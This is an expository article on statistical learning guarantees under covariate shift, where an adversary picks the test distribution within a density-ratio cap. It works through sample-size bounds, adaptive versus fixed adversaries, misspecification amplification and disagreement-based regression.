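# Learning guarantees when an adversary chooses the test distribution and the learner sees no test data

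## What does it mean for an adversary to choose the test distribution?

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives examples with their correct answers and returns a rule for answering new cases. Most of the mathematical theory assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the examples. In practice they often don't. A hospital may start to serve a different town, or spammers may change their habits once a filter is running. This is called distribution shift, and one way to study it is to imagine an adversary who chooses, within some stated limit, which cases the rule will face. Theorists then ask what the learner can still guarantee. The answer is useful even when nobody is malicious, because a guarantee that holds for the worst choice within the limit also holds for every milder one.

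Few guarantees are possible unless the adversary's choice of test distribution is limited. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes generalisation to a new distribution conditional on some assumed relation between training and deployment. The most relevant assumptions here are that the rule linking inputs to answers stays the same and that no kind of input becomes more than C times as common as it was in training. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) makes both assumptions and otherwise lets the adversary choose the test distribution freely.

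### Learning from one distribution

Each input x, such as a patient's record, has a label y, such as whether the patient is ill. The learner sees labelled cases drawn from the training distribution P. A predictor h assigns a label to every input, and a loss measures how bad each prediction is. The risk of h under P is its average loss over cases drawn from P. For yes-or-no labels, the usual loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the risk is the error rate. For numerical labels, the usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true labels.

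The learner never sees P, only n independent draws from it. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on this sample, but this can fail. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives an example in which a predictor that repeats the sample's labels and predicts 0 everywhere else makes no mistakes on the sample but errs on half of all new cases. The usual remedy is to fix a class of predictors before looking at the data and run ERM within it. The class is well-specified ("realizable" in many papers) if it contains the true function.

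The guarantee for a finite, well-specified class has a short proof. A predictor is called bad if its error under P exceeds ε. Any one bad predictor fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn). So in a class of N predictors, the chance that at least one bad predictor fits all n examples is at most N·e^(−εn). With a million predictors and ε = 1%, 1,843 examples bring that chance below 1%.

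Infinite classes need another measure of size. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible labelling. Predictors on a line that output 1 to the left of some cut-off and 0 to the right have d = 1, because none can label the left of two points 0 and the right one 1. Predictors that output 1 only inside an interval have d = 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points and misses the middle one. Up to a constant factor, (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for ERM on a well-specified class to reach error ε with probability 1 − δ.

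The sample comes from P, the error is measured under P, and "with probability 1 − δ" refers to the random draw of the sample from P.

### A cap on how common anything can become

Test cases come from a second distribution, Q. Covariate shift means that Q may change how often each input occurs but not the relation between input and label. Amortila and colleagues, who predict numbers, assume only that the average label at each input x stays the same, and this average as a function of x is their true function. The density ratio bound then requires that Q(A) ≤ C·P(A) for every set A of inputs. C is at least 1 because total probability is one under both distributions, and C = 1 forces Q = P. The bound also means that P is a mixture in which Q has weight 1/C, so the adversary can only choose a subpopulation already present in P.

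Suppose a clinic records nothing about its patients except which of three groups they belong to, and its model has these error rates:

| Patient group | Share under P | Model's error rate | Share under the worst Q, for C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 1% | 0% |
| Chronic condition | 18% | 5% | 80% |
| Rare disorder | 2% | 40% | 20% |

The model errs on 2.5% of patients under P. With C = 10, the adversary can raise the rare group's share from 2% to at most 20%. It gives the remaining 80% to the chronic patients, whose share becomes about 4.4 times as large, well within the cap. The error rises to 12%.

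*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) describes this kind of shift as reweighting. The risk under Q equals the average, under P, of the loss multiplied by the ratio Q/P, so the ratio is the weight that the adversary puts on each case. In the paper, this ratio may depend on the label as well as the input, which gives the adversary more options. In the clinic, an adversary with C = 10 who could reweight by outcome would put as much weight as possible on the misdiagnosed patients, who are 2.5% of the total, and raise the error to 25%. Covariate shift rules this out, because putting extra weight on only the misdiagnosed patients changes the proportion of ill people within each group. The two kinds of shift are the same when the input fully determines the label.

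### Why there has to be a cap

Training data give no information about the labels where P puts no probability, and a well-specified class may not help. Suppose the class is intervals on a line, with points labeled 1 inside the interval and 0 outside, and P is uniform between 0 and 1, where every label is 0. The true interval might run from 2 to 3 or from 4 to 5, and both fit any training sample perfectly. If Q puts all its probability between 2 and 3, the correct label there is always 1 in the first case and always 0 in the second, so the learner's error rates in the two cases add up to 100% whatever it predicts. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the practical example of a system that learned to spot abnormal lung scans before 2019 and so had no examples of COVID-19 to learn from.

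A learner can fail on test inputs that lie very close to its training data. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the training points are the odd multiples of some tiny number, all with label 0, and the test points are the even multiples, all with label 1. The two sets alternate along the line. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both sets, and a simple cut-off rule fits either set perfectly. Yet the best cut-off for the training points is wrong on nearly every test point. The paper also proves that for any learning algorithm there is a labelling, consistent with covariate shift, under which the algorithm errs on at least half of the test cases with probability at least one half. This holds however many unlabelled test inputs the learner gets.

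Requiring only that Q stay where P has some probability does little to fix the problem. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, the problem remains if the unseen points are given a very small weight in training. If the even multiples together have a probability of one in a million under P, a sample of 1,000 has about one chance in a thousand of containing any of them. The density ratio is then finite, but it is a million. C adds a numerical limit on how thinly the training data may cover the places where the test will happen.

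*From Approximation to Emergence* lists three ways in which a predictor with tiny training risk can fail under Q: the test inputs lie outside the regions covered in training, the labels follow a different rule, or the predictor relies on a shortcut that worked only in training. The cap limits the first to the extent that C is moderate, and the covariate shift assumption rules out the second, but the third remains possible. If nearly all the clinic's ill patients went through one particular scanner, a model could do well in training by recognising the scanner, and the adversary would give more weight to the few ill patients who went through another.

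### Who moves when

How much harm the adversary can do also depends on what it knows when it commits to Q. The game goes as follows.

1. The true function, P and the learning algorithm are settled, and the adversary knows all of them.
2. The learner draws its sample from P.
3. The learner trains and outputs a predictor.
4. Test cases arrive at random from Q, and the learner's score is its risk under Q.

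A fixed-in-advance adversary (often called "oblivious" in the literature) chooses Q after step 1. An adaptive adversary chooses Q after step 3, when it can see the finished predictor. Both choose a distribution only once, and the individual test cases are then drawn from it at random.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, express a distinction of this kind as the order of two phrases, "for all" and "with high probability". Carried over to the choice of Q, the two guarantees are:

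- **Fixed in advance:** for each Q within the cap, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the risk under Q is at most ε.
- **Adaptive:** with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the risk is at most ε under every Q within the cap at once.

A guarantee against an adaptive adversary implies one against an adversary who chooses Q beforehand, but the converse is false. Imagine a larger clinic with 1,000 equally common types of patient and a model that is always wrong on exactly ten of them. Which ten depends on the random sample, and every set of ten is equally likely. Let C = 100, which is just enough for Q to put all its weight on any ten types. If the adversary must choose ten types before the sample is drawn, the model is right on all of them with probability about 90%, so its error on Q is zero. An adaptive adversary sees the model first and chooses the ten types it gets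 wrong, so the error is 100% every time.

The order matters here only because the sample determines where the model makes mistakes. If the model failed on the same ten types whatever the sample, a fixed-in-advance adversary could work out those types from the algorithm and do just as well as an adaptive one. Randomising the training can therefore help a learner against a fixed-in-advance adversary, but not against an adaptive one, who sees the result.

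When the adversary has only k candidate distributions, the gap is easy to close. If the fixed-in-advance guarantee is proved for each with failure probability δ/k, all k guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. This argument doesn't work in general under a density ratio cap, which usually permits infinitely many distributions. But the cap ensures that Q(A) ≤ C·P(A) for every permitted Q and every event A, so a single bound on the predictor's errors under P gives a bound for every permitted Q, looser by an amount that depends on C.

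Both orders appear in the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose learner may decline to answer and sees the test inputs first. One theorem puts "for any P and Q" outside the probability, and the other puts "for all test sets" inside it, because a "white-box" adversary picks the test inputs after inspecting the trained classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues also explain why a learner that must always answer needs some limit on the adversary, who could otherwise find a single mistake and repeat it until the test contains nothing else. A cap of C prevents this unless the mistake had a probability of at least 1/C in training.

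Evasion attacks and data poisoning are different problems that share much of the same vocabulary. In an evasion attack, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it, the attacker alters individual test inputs so that they still resemble the originals but get a different prediction. The adversary here changes only how often each input appears. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, whereas here the training sample is drawn from P and left unaltered. Poisoning is easy to confuse with this setting because Blanc and colleagues, and more recently Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, use "oblivious" and "adaptive" for adversaries who tamper with the learner's data. Their results about when adaptivity matters don't automatically apply here.

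### What the learner knows about Q

Amortila and colleagues assume the learner knows almost nothing about the test distribution Q. The training and test distributions share the true function and their density ratio is at most C, but otherwise Q "can be adaptively and adversarially chosen". The learner gets no test examples, labeled or unlabeled, and no information about which shifts are likely. It does have a class of predictors, at least one of which is close to the true function at every input, but this is information about the function, not Q.

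This excludes most standard methods. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) describes the usual problem as one in which the learner has labelled training cases and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution. The learner can then estimate the ratio Q/P and weight each training case accordingly, a method called importance weighting. Without the test inputs, it cannot estimate the ratio. Amortila and colleagues also rule out robust methods that start from a restricted family of candidate test distributions, since choosing the family requires knowledge of Q. The learner can still influence whether its errors are spread thinly over many inputs or concentrated in a small region that the adversary can give more weight.

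A learner with no data from Q can't check C, so C has to be an assumption about the adversary. ERM doesn't use C, which appears only in the guarantee. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) states that much existing work assumes a uniformly bounded density ratio and that this assumption frequently fails in practice. It can fail even for shifts that look harmless. If x is normal with variance 1 and its mean moves from 0 to 0.1, the two density curves nearly coincide, but their ratio is e^(0.1x − 0.005), which grows without limit as x increases, so no finite C bounds it.

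## How much can the adversary raise the error when the model class is right?

The adversary can multiply the error by at most C. When the class contains the true function, more training data still pushes the error towards zero on every permitted Q, and in the basic cases about C times as much data offsets the shift. For some training distributions, no method can offset it with less data, even one that knows Q exactly.

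### The largest probability an event can reach

For any set A of inputs, the cap gives Q(A) ≤ C·P(A). No probability exceeds 1, so Q(A) is at most min(1, C·P(A)). The adversary can always reach this value.

- If P(A) is at least 1/C, let Q be P restricted to A and rescaled to a total of 1. Every input in A becomes 1/P(A) times as likely, which is within the cap, and Q(A) = 1.
- If P(A) is below 1/C, let Q make every input in A exactly C times as likely and multiply the probability of everything else by (1 − C·P(A))/(1 − P(A)). This multiplier is never above 1, the total comes to 1, and Q(A) = C·P(A).

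Suppose the input determines the label, and let A be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. If its error under P is 0.1% and C = 50, its error is at most 5% under every permitted Q. The worst Q makes the misclassified inputs 50 times as common and all other inputs about 5% less common. A classifier with an error of 2% under P has no useful guarantee at C = 50, because the adversary can choose a Q that contains only inputs the classifier gets wrong.

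A similar bound holds for numerical losses. Because the loss is never negative and the adversary's weight Q/P on each case never exceeds C, the risk under Q is at most C times the risk under P. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, call this the standard bound and warn that it may be too pessimistic. The bound is exact only if all the loss occurs in a region with probability 1/C or less under P. In the three-group clinic of the previous section, for example, the bound for C = 10 is 25%, but the risk under the worst Q was only 12%.

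### How many examples the learner needs

To guarantee an error of at most ε under every Q, the learner needs an error of at most ε/C under P. For classification with a well-specified class, the results for a single distribution therefore apply with ε/C in place of ε. In a class of N predictors, the chance that some predictor with error above ε/C under P fits all n examples is at most N·e^(−εn/C). With a million predictors, a target error of 1% and 99% confidence, the learner needs 1,843 examples without shift and 18,421 with C = 10.

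For an infinite class with VC dimension d, the same substitution gives a sample size of order C·(d·log(C/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, or about C·d/ε ignoring logarithms. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) shows more generally that any class that is efficiently learnable from one distribution remains learnable under a bounded ratio, with a sample size polynomial in the ratio. The result guarantees only polynomial growth because efficient learnability guarantees only a sample size polynomial in 1/ε.

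Regression needs a different proof. When labels are noisy, even the true function f\* doesn't fit the sample exactly, so the learner can't discard every predictor that makes a mistake. Amortila and colleagues instead compare the squared loss of each predictor f with that of f\*. Error here means the mean squared distance between f and f\*, so noise in the labels doesn't count towards it. The proof below is for a well-specified finite class F, with all labels and predictions between 0 and 1.

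1. For each example, take the squared loss of f minus the squared loss of f\*. The expected value of this difference is exactly the error of f under P.
2. The variance of the difference is at most four times that error. A predictor close to f\* makes nearly the same mistakes on the noisy labels as f\* does, so most of the noise cancels.
3. Bernstein's inequality, which gives tight bounds for averages with small variance, then applies to all the predictors in F together.
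4. ERM picks a predictor whose loss on the sample is no higher than that of f\*. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error under P is therefore at most (56/3)·ln(|F|/δ)/n, where |F| is the number of predictors.
5. Multiplying by C gives a bound for every permitted Q, of order C·log(|F|/δ)/n.

Because of Step 2, the learner needs only C times as many examples to make up for the shift. Without it, the usual argument gives an error that falls only as 1/√n, so the bound under Q would be of order C/√n and the learner would need C² times as many examples. If the model class is imperfect, the bound also includes a term that doesn't shrink with n.

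### What "effective sample size" means

Amortila and colleagues interpret the factor C as a reduction in the effective sample size from n to n/C. This can be taken fairly literally. P is a mixture in which Q has weight 1/C, so we can treat each training example as drawn from Q with probability 1/C. If C = 50, about 2,000 of 100,000 training examples are then ordinary draws from Q. Nobody can tell which ones they are, but a classifier that fits the whole sample must fit them too. The standard theorem for a single distribution therefore applies to Q, with n/C examples in place of n.

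Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, construct a case where the remaining examples are worthless. Under Q, each input is a sequence of random plus and minus ones, and the functions in the class are weighted sums of its entries. An input from P is drawn from Q with probability 1/C and is otherwise a sequence of zeros. Every function in the class equals 0 on the all-zero sequence, so those examples don't help identify the true function. For functions with D free weights and label noise of variance σ², Ma and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an expected squared error below the order of σ²·C·D/n once the sample is reasonably large, compared with σ²·D/n without shift.

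Dividing the sample size by C has the same effect as multiplying the error by C only when the error falls as 1/n. For one infinite class that Ma and colleagues study, the best achievable error without shift falls as n^(−2/3). Multiplying this by C gives C·n^(−2/3), but replacing n by n/C gives (C/n)^(2/3), which is smaller. The smaller figure is correct, up to logarithmic factors. Kernel ridge regression, which fits the data while penalising complicated functions, achieves it if the penalty becomes lighter as C grows. The method requires the value of C but no other information about Q.

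ERM may not achieve the best rate, even when its class is the smallest ball of functions that contains the true one. Ma and colleagues give examples in which C grows as n^(2/3) and the worst-case error of ERM never falls below a fixed constant, while that of ridge regression shrinks as n^(−2/9). Both methods achieve the best rate when P and Q are the same. So for rich classes, the shift makes the choice of method matter even when the class is right.

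### Why the factor C cannot be removed in general

A single rare input is enough to show this for classification. Suppose two functions in the class agree everywhere except at one input, a, which has probability 2ε/C under P and 2ε under Q. If a doesn't appear in the sample, the learner can't tell from the data which function is the true one. Any label it chooses for a is wrong for one of the two, and a wrong label gives an error of 2ε under Q, twice the target.

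The sample misses a with probability (1 − 2ε/C)^n. For at least one of the two functions, the learner fails with at least half that probability. For 99% confidence with ε = 1%, the learner needs at least 194 examples when C = 1 and 9,779 when C = 50. Replacing a with d rare inputs, which the class can label in every possible way, gives a lower bound of order C·d/ε on the number of examples. This matches the upper bound apart from the logarithms.

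Knowing Q wouldn't help, because the learner is missing a label. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) shows the same obstacle in a task that looks easier, estimating the average of an unknown bounded function under Q. If a fraction 2ε of the test cases fall where the density ratio exceeds B, even a learner that knows both distributions exactly needs on the order of B/ε labelled examples to estimate the average within ε. This is again because the region has probability below 2ε/B in training, so a smaller sample will probably miss it.

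The adversary in these constructions can fix Q before the sample is drawn, without seeing the trained predictor, because it knows P and therefore knows where the training data will be sparse.

### When an adaptive adversary does more damage

The upper bounds above hold against an adaptive adversary with no extra term, because an error of at most ε/C under P implies an error of at most ε under every permitted Q.

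Adaptivity can still change the error itself a great deal, because an adversary that must choose in advance may be unable to get close to the bound. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs with arbitrary labels, and the class contains every possible labelling, so it is well-specified whatever the true labels are. The learner sees 2,000 random draws and memorises their labels. For each input it hasn't seen, it chooses a label with a single coin toss and keeps it.

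Any given input is missing from the sample with probability 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%. On average 135 inputs are missing and the learner guesses wrong on about 68 of them, so its error under P is about 6.8%. The two kinds of adversary, both with C = 10, now do very differently:

- **Fixed in advance:** Every input has the same 6.8% chance of ending up with the wrong label, so the expected error is 6.8% for every Q. The adversary can put all its weight on 100 inputs, but this only makes the outcome more variable. The error will usually land somewhere between 2% and 12%.
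- **Adaptive:** The adversary sees which 68 or so inputs are wrong and raises the probability of each from 0.1% to 1%. The error is about 68%, ten times the error under P and the most that the formula allows.

Unlike in the rare-input construction, P is uniform here. The adversary cannot determine from P where the learner will be ignorant, because that depends only on the sample.

Two changes would help this learner against the adaptive adversary. The first is to toss a fresh coin every time an unseen input comes up, so that there are no fixed mistakes to find. The adversary's best response is then to test only on unseen inputs, and the error falls from 68% to 50%. The second is to collect more data. Increasing the sample from 2,000 draws to about 4,300 reduces the error under the adaptive adversary from 68% to the original 6.8%. That is far less than ten times the data, because the share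 of unseen inputs falls exponentially with the sample size when all inputs are equally likely. The factor C in the general bound is a worst case over training distributions, and a uniform distribution over a small set of inputs is among the easiest for the learner.

### A weaker condition than a cap on every event

A density ratio bound restricts even events that hardly matter. Something that happens in one test case in a billion barely affects the error, yet if it was rarer still in training it can make C enormous. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use a more forgiving quantity, the ε-weight ratio, which they take from earlier work on domain adaptation. For a target error ε, it is

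ρ(ε) = the smallest value of P(E)/Q(E) over all events E with Q(E) ≥ ε.

Strictly, ρ is an infimum, since there may be no event that attains it. It lies between 0 and 1, and is at least 1/C when the density ratio is bounded by C. If ρ(1%) = 0.2, anything that makes up at least 1% of test cases was at least a fifth as common in training.

Aaronson and colleagues prove that, for a well-specified class with VC dimension d, a sample size of order

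(d/(ε·ρ(ε)))·log(1/(δ·ε·ρ(ε)))

is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class that fits the whole training sample then has an error of at most ε under Q. The proof takes two lines. If a classifier's error region has probability at least ε under Q, its probability under P is at least ε·ρ(ε). The standard theorem for P, with ε·ρ(ε) in place of ε, says that a sample of this size will expose every such classifier. The same sample also works for all distributions Q whose ratio at ε is at least some value r, if r replaces ρ(ε) in the formula, so an adaptive adversary again costs nothing extra.

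This gives a finite bound for the example that ended the previous section, where the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 moves from 0 to 0.1 and C is infinite. There ρ(1%) is about 0.76, so the learner needs only about a third more examples, apart from the logarithm. If the mean moves by 1 instead, it needs about 23 times as many. Because two normal distributions with the same variance and different means violate every finite cap, Adil and Błasiok allow the ratio to exceed B on a small fraction of the test cases. If that fraction is at most ε/2, then ρ(ε) is at least 1/(2B), because at least half of the Q-probability of any event E with Q(E) ≥ ε lies where the ratio is at most B.

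The drawback is that the guarantee stops at some level of accuracy. Suppose 0.5% of a hospital's test scans come from a new machine that produces images unlike any in training, and the other 99.5% follow the training distribution. C is infinite because the new machine's scans have probability 0.5% under Q and zero under P. The ratio at 1% is about one half, so twice the usual number of examples guarantees an error of at most 1%. The ratio at 0.5% is zero, so this theorem can't guarantee an error of 0.5% or less with any amount of training data.

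Aaronson and colleagues think the ratio is zero in most practical cases of interest, and they turn to functions that depend on only a few features of the input. The requirement on the two distributions can also be weakened by defining the ratio only over sets on which some classifier in the class disagrees with the true function, since the proof uses no others. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes a weight ratio of this kind, taken over a chosen collection of sets, and suggests that adaptation should be possible under covariate shift when the ratio is bounded away from zero.

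For cut-off rules on a line, the sets that matter are intervals. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, the training points are the odd multiples of a tiny number and the test points are the even ones. The two distributions have no point in common, so the ratio over all events is zero. But any interval of noticeable length contains almost equal shares of both. So if the true function is a cut-off, any cut-off that is nearly always right on the odd multiples is also nearly always right on the even ones. The original example doesn't meet this condition, because no single cut-off fits both sets of labels.

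## What happens when no model in the class is exactly right?

A straight line can't match a curved relationship exactly, however much data the learner collects. Some error always remains, and an adversary with density ratio bound C can make it up to C times as large. ERM's error can grow by the full factor of C even with unlimited data, and even when its class contains another predictor that does well on every test distribution. Another method avoids this without any knowledge of Q, but the only known way to run it is far too slow for large classes.

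### How ERM behaves with an imperfect class

A class has sup-norm misspecification ε∞ if it contains a predictor f̄ that is within ε∞ of the true function f\* at every input. A well-specified class has ε∞ = 0. Suppose f\* is x² for inputs between 0 and 1, and the class consists of straight lines. The line x − 1/8 is never off by more than 1/8, and no other line does better, so ε∞ = 1/8.

Risk in this section means the mean squared distance from f\*, as in the regression bound for well-specified classes. The predictor f̄ has risk at most ε∞² under every Q, with or without a cap on the density ratio, but the learner doesn't know which predictor f̄ is.

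For a finite class F, with labels and predictions between 0 and 1, Amortila and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the risk of ERM under every permitted Q is at most

C·(3ε∞² + (56/3)·ln(|F|/δ)/n).

Up to constants, this is C·ε∞² + C·log(|F|/δ)/n. The second term is the same as for a well-specified class. The first term does not depend on the sample size n.

The proof follows the one for well-specified classes, except that it compares each predictor with f̄ instead of f\*. Because f̄ is slightly wrong, the noise cancels less completely, and the variance of the difference in loss gains a term of 16ε∞². Bernstein's inequality then bounds the risk under P by 3ε∞² plus the term that shrinks with n, and the adversary can multiply this total by up to C. With unlimited data, the factor of 3 disappears because ERM picks the predictor with the lowest risk under P. That risk is at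 most the risk of f̄, so the predictor's risk under Q is at most C·ε∞².

With a million predictors, 99% confidence and ε∞ = 0.1, the bound under P is 0.03 + 344/n. The two terms are equal at about 11,500 examples, and adding more data beyond that can at most halve the bound.

### An example with two predictors

The constant part of the bound arises even with a class of just two predictors, so it is not an artefact of the proof. Suppose the true function is 0 everywhere and one small region of inputs has probability 0.04 under P. With C = 25, the adversary can put the entire test distribution inside that region.

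| Predictor | Prediction in the region | Prediction elsewhere | Risk under P | Risk under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| Bad | 0.49 | 0 | 0.0096 | 0.24 |

The good predictor is within 0.1 of the truth everywhere, so ε∞ = 0.1. The bad predictor is perfect on 96% of training inputs and far off on the rest, and its average loss under P is slightly lower than the good predictor's. ERM therefore selects the bad predictor, which has 24 times the good predictor's risk on the test distribution.

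More data makes ERM more likely to pick the bad predictor. If the labels are all exactly 0, ERM picks it whenever less than about 4.16% of the sample falls in the region. This happens about 60% of the time with 1,000 examples, 80% with 10,000 and 99.6% with 100,000. The choice is correct by ERM's own standard, since the bad predictor has lower expected loss under P.

The general construction from Amortila and colleagues works for any C and ε∞ with √C·ε∞ ≤ 1/2. The region has probability 1/C under P, and inside it the bad predictor is off by just under √C·ε∞. Its risk is then just below ε∞² under P and arbitrarily close to C·ε∞² under Q, which matches the upper bound for unlimited data. They call this misspecification amplification and find it more worrying than the loss of effective sample size, because it persists however much data the learner has and because the class contains a predictor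 that avoids it.

A fixed-in-advance adversary can do just as much damage here, because P and the class determine which predictor ERM will settle on.

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) helps to explain how a predictor can look better under P and be so much worse under Q. It splits the risk into three parts: the risk of the best predictor in the class, the mean squared distance between that predictor and the learner's choice, and twice the average product of the best predictor's error and the learner's deviation from that predictor. In the example, the parts come to 0.0100 + 0.0157 − 0.0161 = 0.0096 under P and 0.01 + 0.152 + 0.078 = 0.24 under Q. The product is negative under P because, on most training inputs, the learner's choice departs from the best predictor in the direction that cancels the best predictor's error. It is positive under Q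 because the adversary removes all those inputs, and in the remaining region the error and the deviation have the same sign.

Tang and colleagues call the product term error amplification or de-amplification, and they add its average over the training distribution to the ERM bound. C still multiplies every term. For the example with unlimited data, their bound gives 0.65 and the general bound, with its factor of 3, gives 0.75, while the true value is 0.24. They mainly use the idea to choose which inputs to label. In their experiments, a selection rule that accounted for the product did better than rules based only on how informative or how representative the inputs were.

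### Why the error has to be small at every input

Most learning theory measures how imperfect a class is by its average error under P, which isn't enough here. If the class contains only the bad predictor, its average squared error under P is 0.0096, slightly lower than if it contained only the good one. But a "proper" learner, which must output a member of the class, has to output the bad predictor, whose risk under Q is 0.24. As Amortila and colleagues point out, no proper learner can avoid amplification under the average-case assumption. The sup-norm assumption guarantees that the class contains a predictor that is close to the truth at every point, and therefore under any Q.

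The assumption also fits existing results on what neural networks can represent, which usually measure approximation error at the worst input. One can take ε∞ for a network of a given size from such a result and put it into the bound.

A sup-norm bound can be far too pessimistic when the class fits poorly only on rare inputs, because a single input can determine ε∞. Suppose the best model in a hospital's class is within 0.02 of the truth for every patient except those with a one-in-a-million condition, where it is off by 0.6. Then ε∞ is 0.6, and any bound in terms of ε∞² is close to useless. Yet with C = 25, at most 25 test patients in a million can have the condition, so the model's risk under the worst Q is only about 0.0004.

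### Standard remedies

If the learner knew Q, importance weighting would solve the example. The weights would be 25 inside the region and 0 outside, so ERM would compare 0.24 with 0.01. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (Liu and Guo, 2025) analyses this kind of weighting for kernel methods when the true function lies outside the class. The risks in that paper converge to zero, but it uses "misspecified" in a milder sense, where functions in the class can come arbitrarily close to the true function on average if they are allowed to be more complex. A learner with no information about Q cannot compute the weights, and the convergence result does not apply when ε∞ is fixed.

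Several methods that don't need Q also fall short. One is Audibert's star algorithm, a refinement of ERM for misspecified classes. It first runs ERM, then considers every weighted average of the ERM choice and one other predictor, and outputs the average that fits best. In the example, the best mixture gives the two predictors almost equal weight. It predicts 0.30 in the region and 0.05 elsewhere, which lowers the risk under P from 0.0096 to 0.0059. Its risk under Q is 0.09, well below ERM's 0.24 but still nine times the good predictor's. When the bad predictor's error in the region is exactly √C·ε∞, Amortila and colleagues calculate the star algorithm's risk as ¼(√C + 1)²·ε∞², which for large C is about a quarter of C·ε∞². So mixing reduces the risk by a constant factor, but the risk still grows with C. Other aggregation methods that output weighted averages of predictors have the same problem,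 because with two predictors they choose from the same set of mixtures.

Since the assumption is about the largest error, one could use sup-norm regression, which chooses the predictor whose largest deviation from any label in the sample is smallest. This works in the noiseless example, because 0.1 is less than 0.49, but it can fail when labels are noisy. Consider a single input whose label is 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, and two candidate predictions, 1/4 and 1/2. The true average is 1/4. Once the sample contains a label of 1, the largest deviation is 3/4 for the correct candidate and only 1/2 for the other. Sup-norm regression then chooses the wrong candidate however much more data it sees, even though the class is well-specified and there is no shift. Amortila and colleagues believe that it would avoid amplification if the noise were spread uniformly over a known range, but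 that is a strong assumption.

### Disagreement-based regression

The bad predictor beats the good one because it does slightly better on each of the many inputs outside the region. It would lose if the comparison left those inputs out. Amortila and colleagues base their method, disagreement-based regression, on this observation.

Ideally, the learner would judge a candidate f only on inputs where f is further from the truth than f̄ is, but it can't identify these inputs directly because it knows neither f\* nor f̄. However, f̄ is always within ε∞ of f\*, so wherever f and f̄ differ by at least 2ε∞, f must be at least as far from the truth as f̄. Wherever they differ by less, f is within 3ε∞ of the truth, and its error there is tolerable. The learner can therefore choose inputs by how much f and f̄ differ, without knowing f\*. It doesn't need to know f̄ either, because it compares f with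 every member of the class, including f̄.

The procedure has a threshold τ and works like this:

1. Take a pair of predictors, a candidate f and a competitor g. Keep only the training examples where their predictions differ by at least τ.
2. On each of these examples, take the squared loss of f minus the squared loss of g. Add up the differences and divide by n, the size of the whole sample. The result is the score of f against g, and a positive score means that g fits better.
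3. Find the highest score of f against any competitor in the class.
4. Output the predictor for which this highest score is lowest.

As a formula, the output is the f that minimises

max over g of (1/n)·Σ W(xᵢ)·[(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²],

where W(x) is 1 if |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ τ and 0 otherwise.

In the example with τ = 0.3, the two predictors differ by 0.39 inside the region and by 0.1 outside it, so the filter keeps only the points inside the region. With a large sample, the scores are as follows.

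| Candidate | Score against the good predictor | Score against the bad predictor | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | −0.0092 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.0092 | 0 | 0.0092 |

The method outputs the good predictor and needs very little data to do so. When all labels are 0, one training example from the region is enough, and a sample of 113 contains at least one such example with probability 99%.

Only the filter makes this procedure differ from ordinary ERM. With τ = 0, every example counts and the highest score of f is its average loss minus the lowest average loss in the class, so the procedure reduces to ERM. In the example, any τ up to 0.1 keeps all the inputs and gives ERM's answer, while any τ above 0.39 keeps none and leaves a tie. For values in between, the procedure picks the good predictor.

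Subtracting the competitor's loss matters when labels are noisy. The set of inputs on which two predictors disagree varies from pair to pair, both in size and in how noisy its labels are. Without the subtraction, a nearly perfect candidate could get a terrible score just because some competitor disagrees with it on a large, noisy set. Subtracting prevents this because the noise affects both losses and cancels on average.

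### What the method guarantees

The main theorem of Amortila and colleagues concerns the inputs where the chosen predictor f̂ makes large errors. Suppose τ is at least 3ε∞. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the average under P of

(squared error of f̂) − ε∞²,

counted only where f̂ is off by τ + ε∞ or more, is at most (160/3)·ln(2|F|/δ)/n.

With τ = 3ε∞, this leads quickly to a bound for the test distribution:

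- Where f̂ is off by less than 4ε∞, its squared error is below 16ε∞². The adversary can put as much weight as it likes on these inputs and the risk from them still won't exceed 16ε∞².
- Where f̂ is off by 4ε∞ or more, split its squared error into ε∞² and the excess over ε∞². The ε∞² adds at most one more ε∞² to the risk. The adversary can multiply the excess by C, but by the theorem the excess shrinks as 1/n.

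The risk under every permitted Q is therefore at most

17ε∞² + C·(160/3)·ln(2|F|/δ)/n.

The part of the bound that doesn't shrink no longer depends on C. Like the earlier bounds, this one holds against an adaptive adversary. For a well-specified class, a small enough τ gives the same rate as ERM, so the extra protection worsens the bound only by constants.

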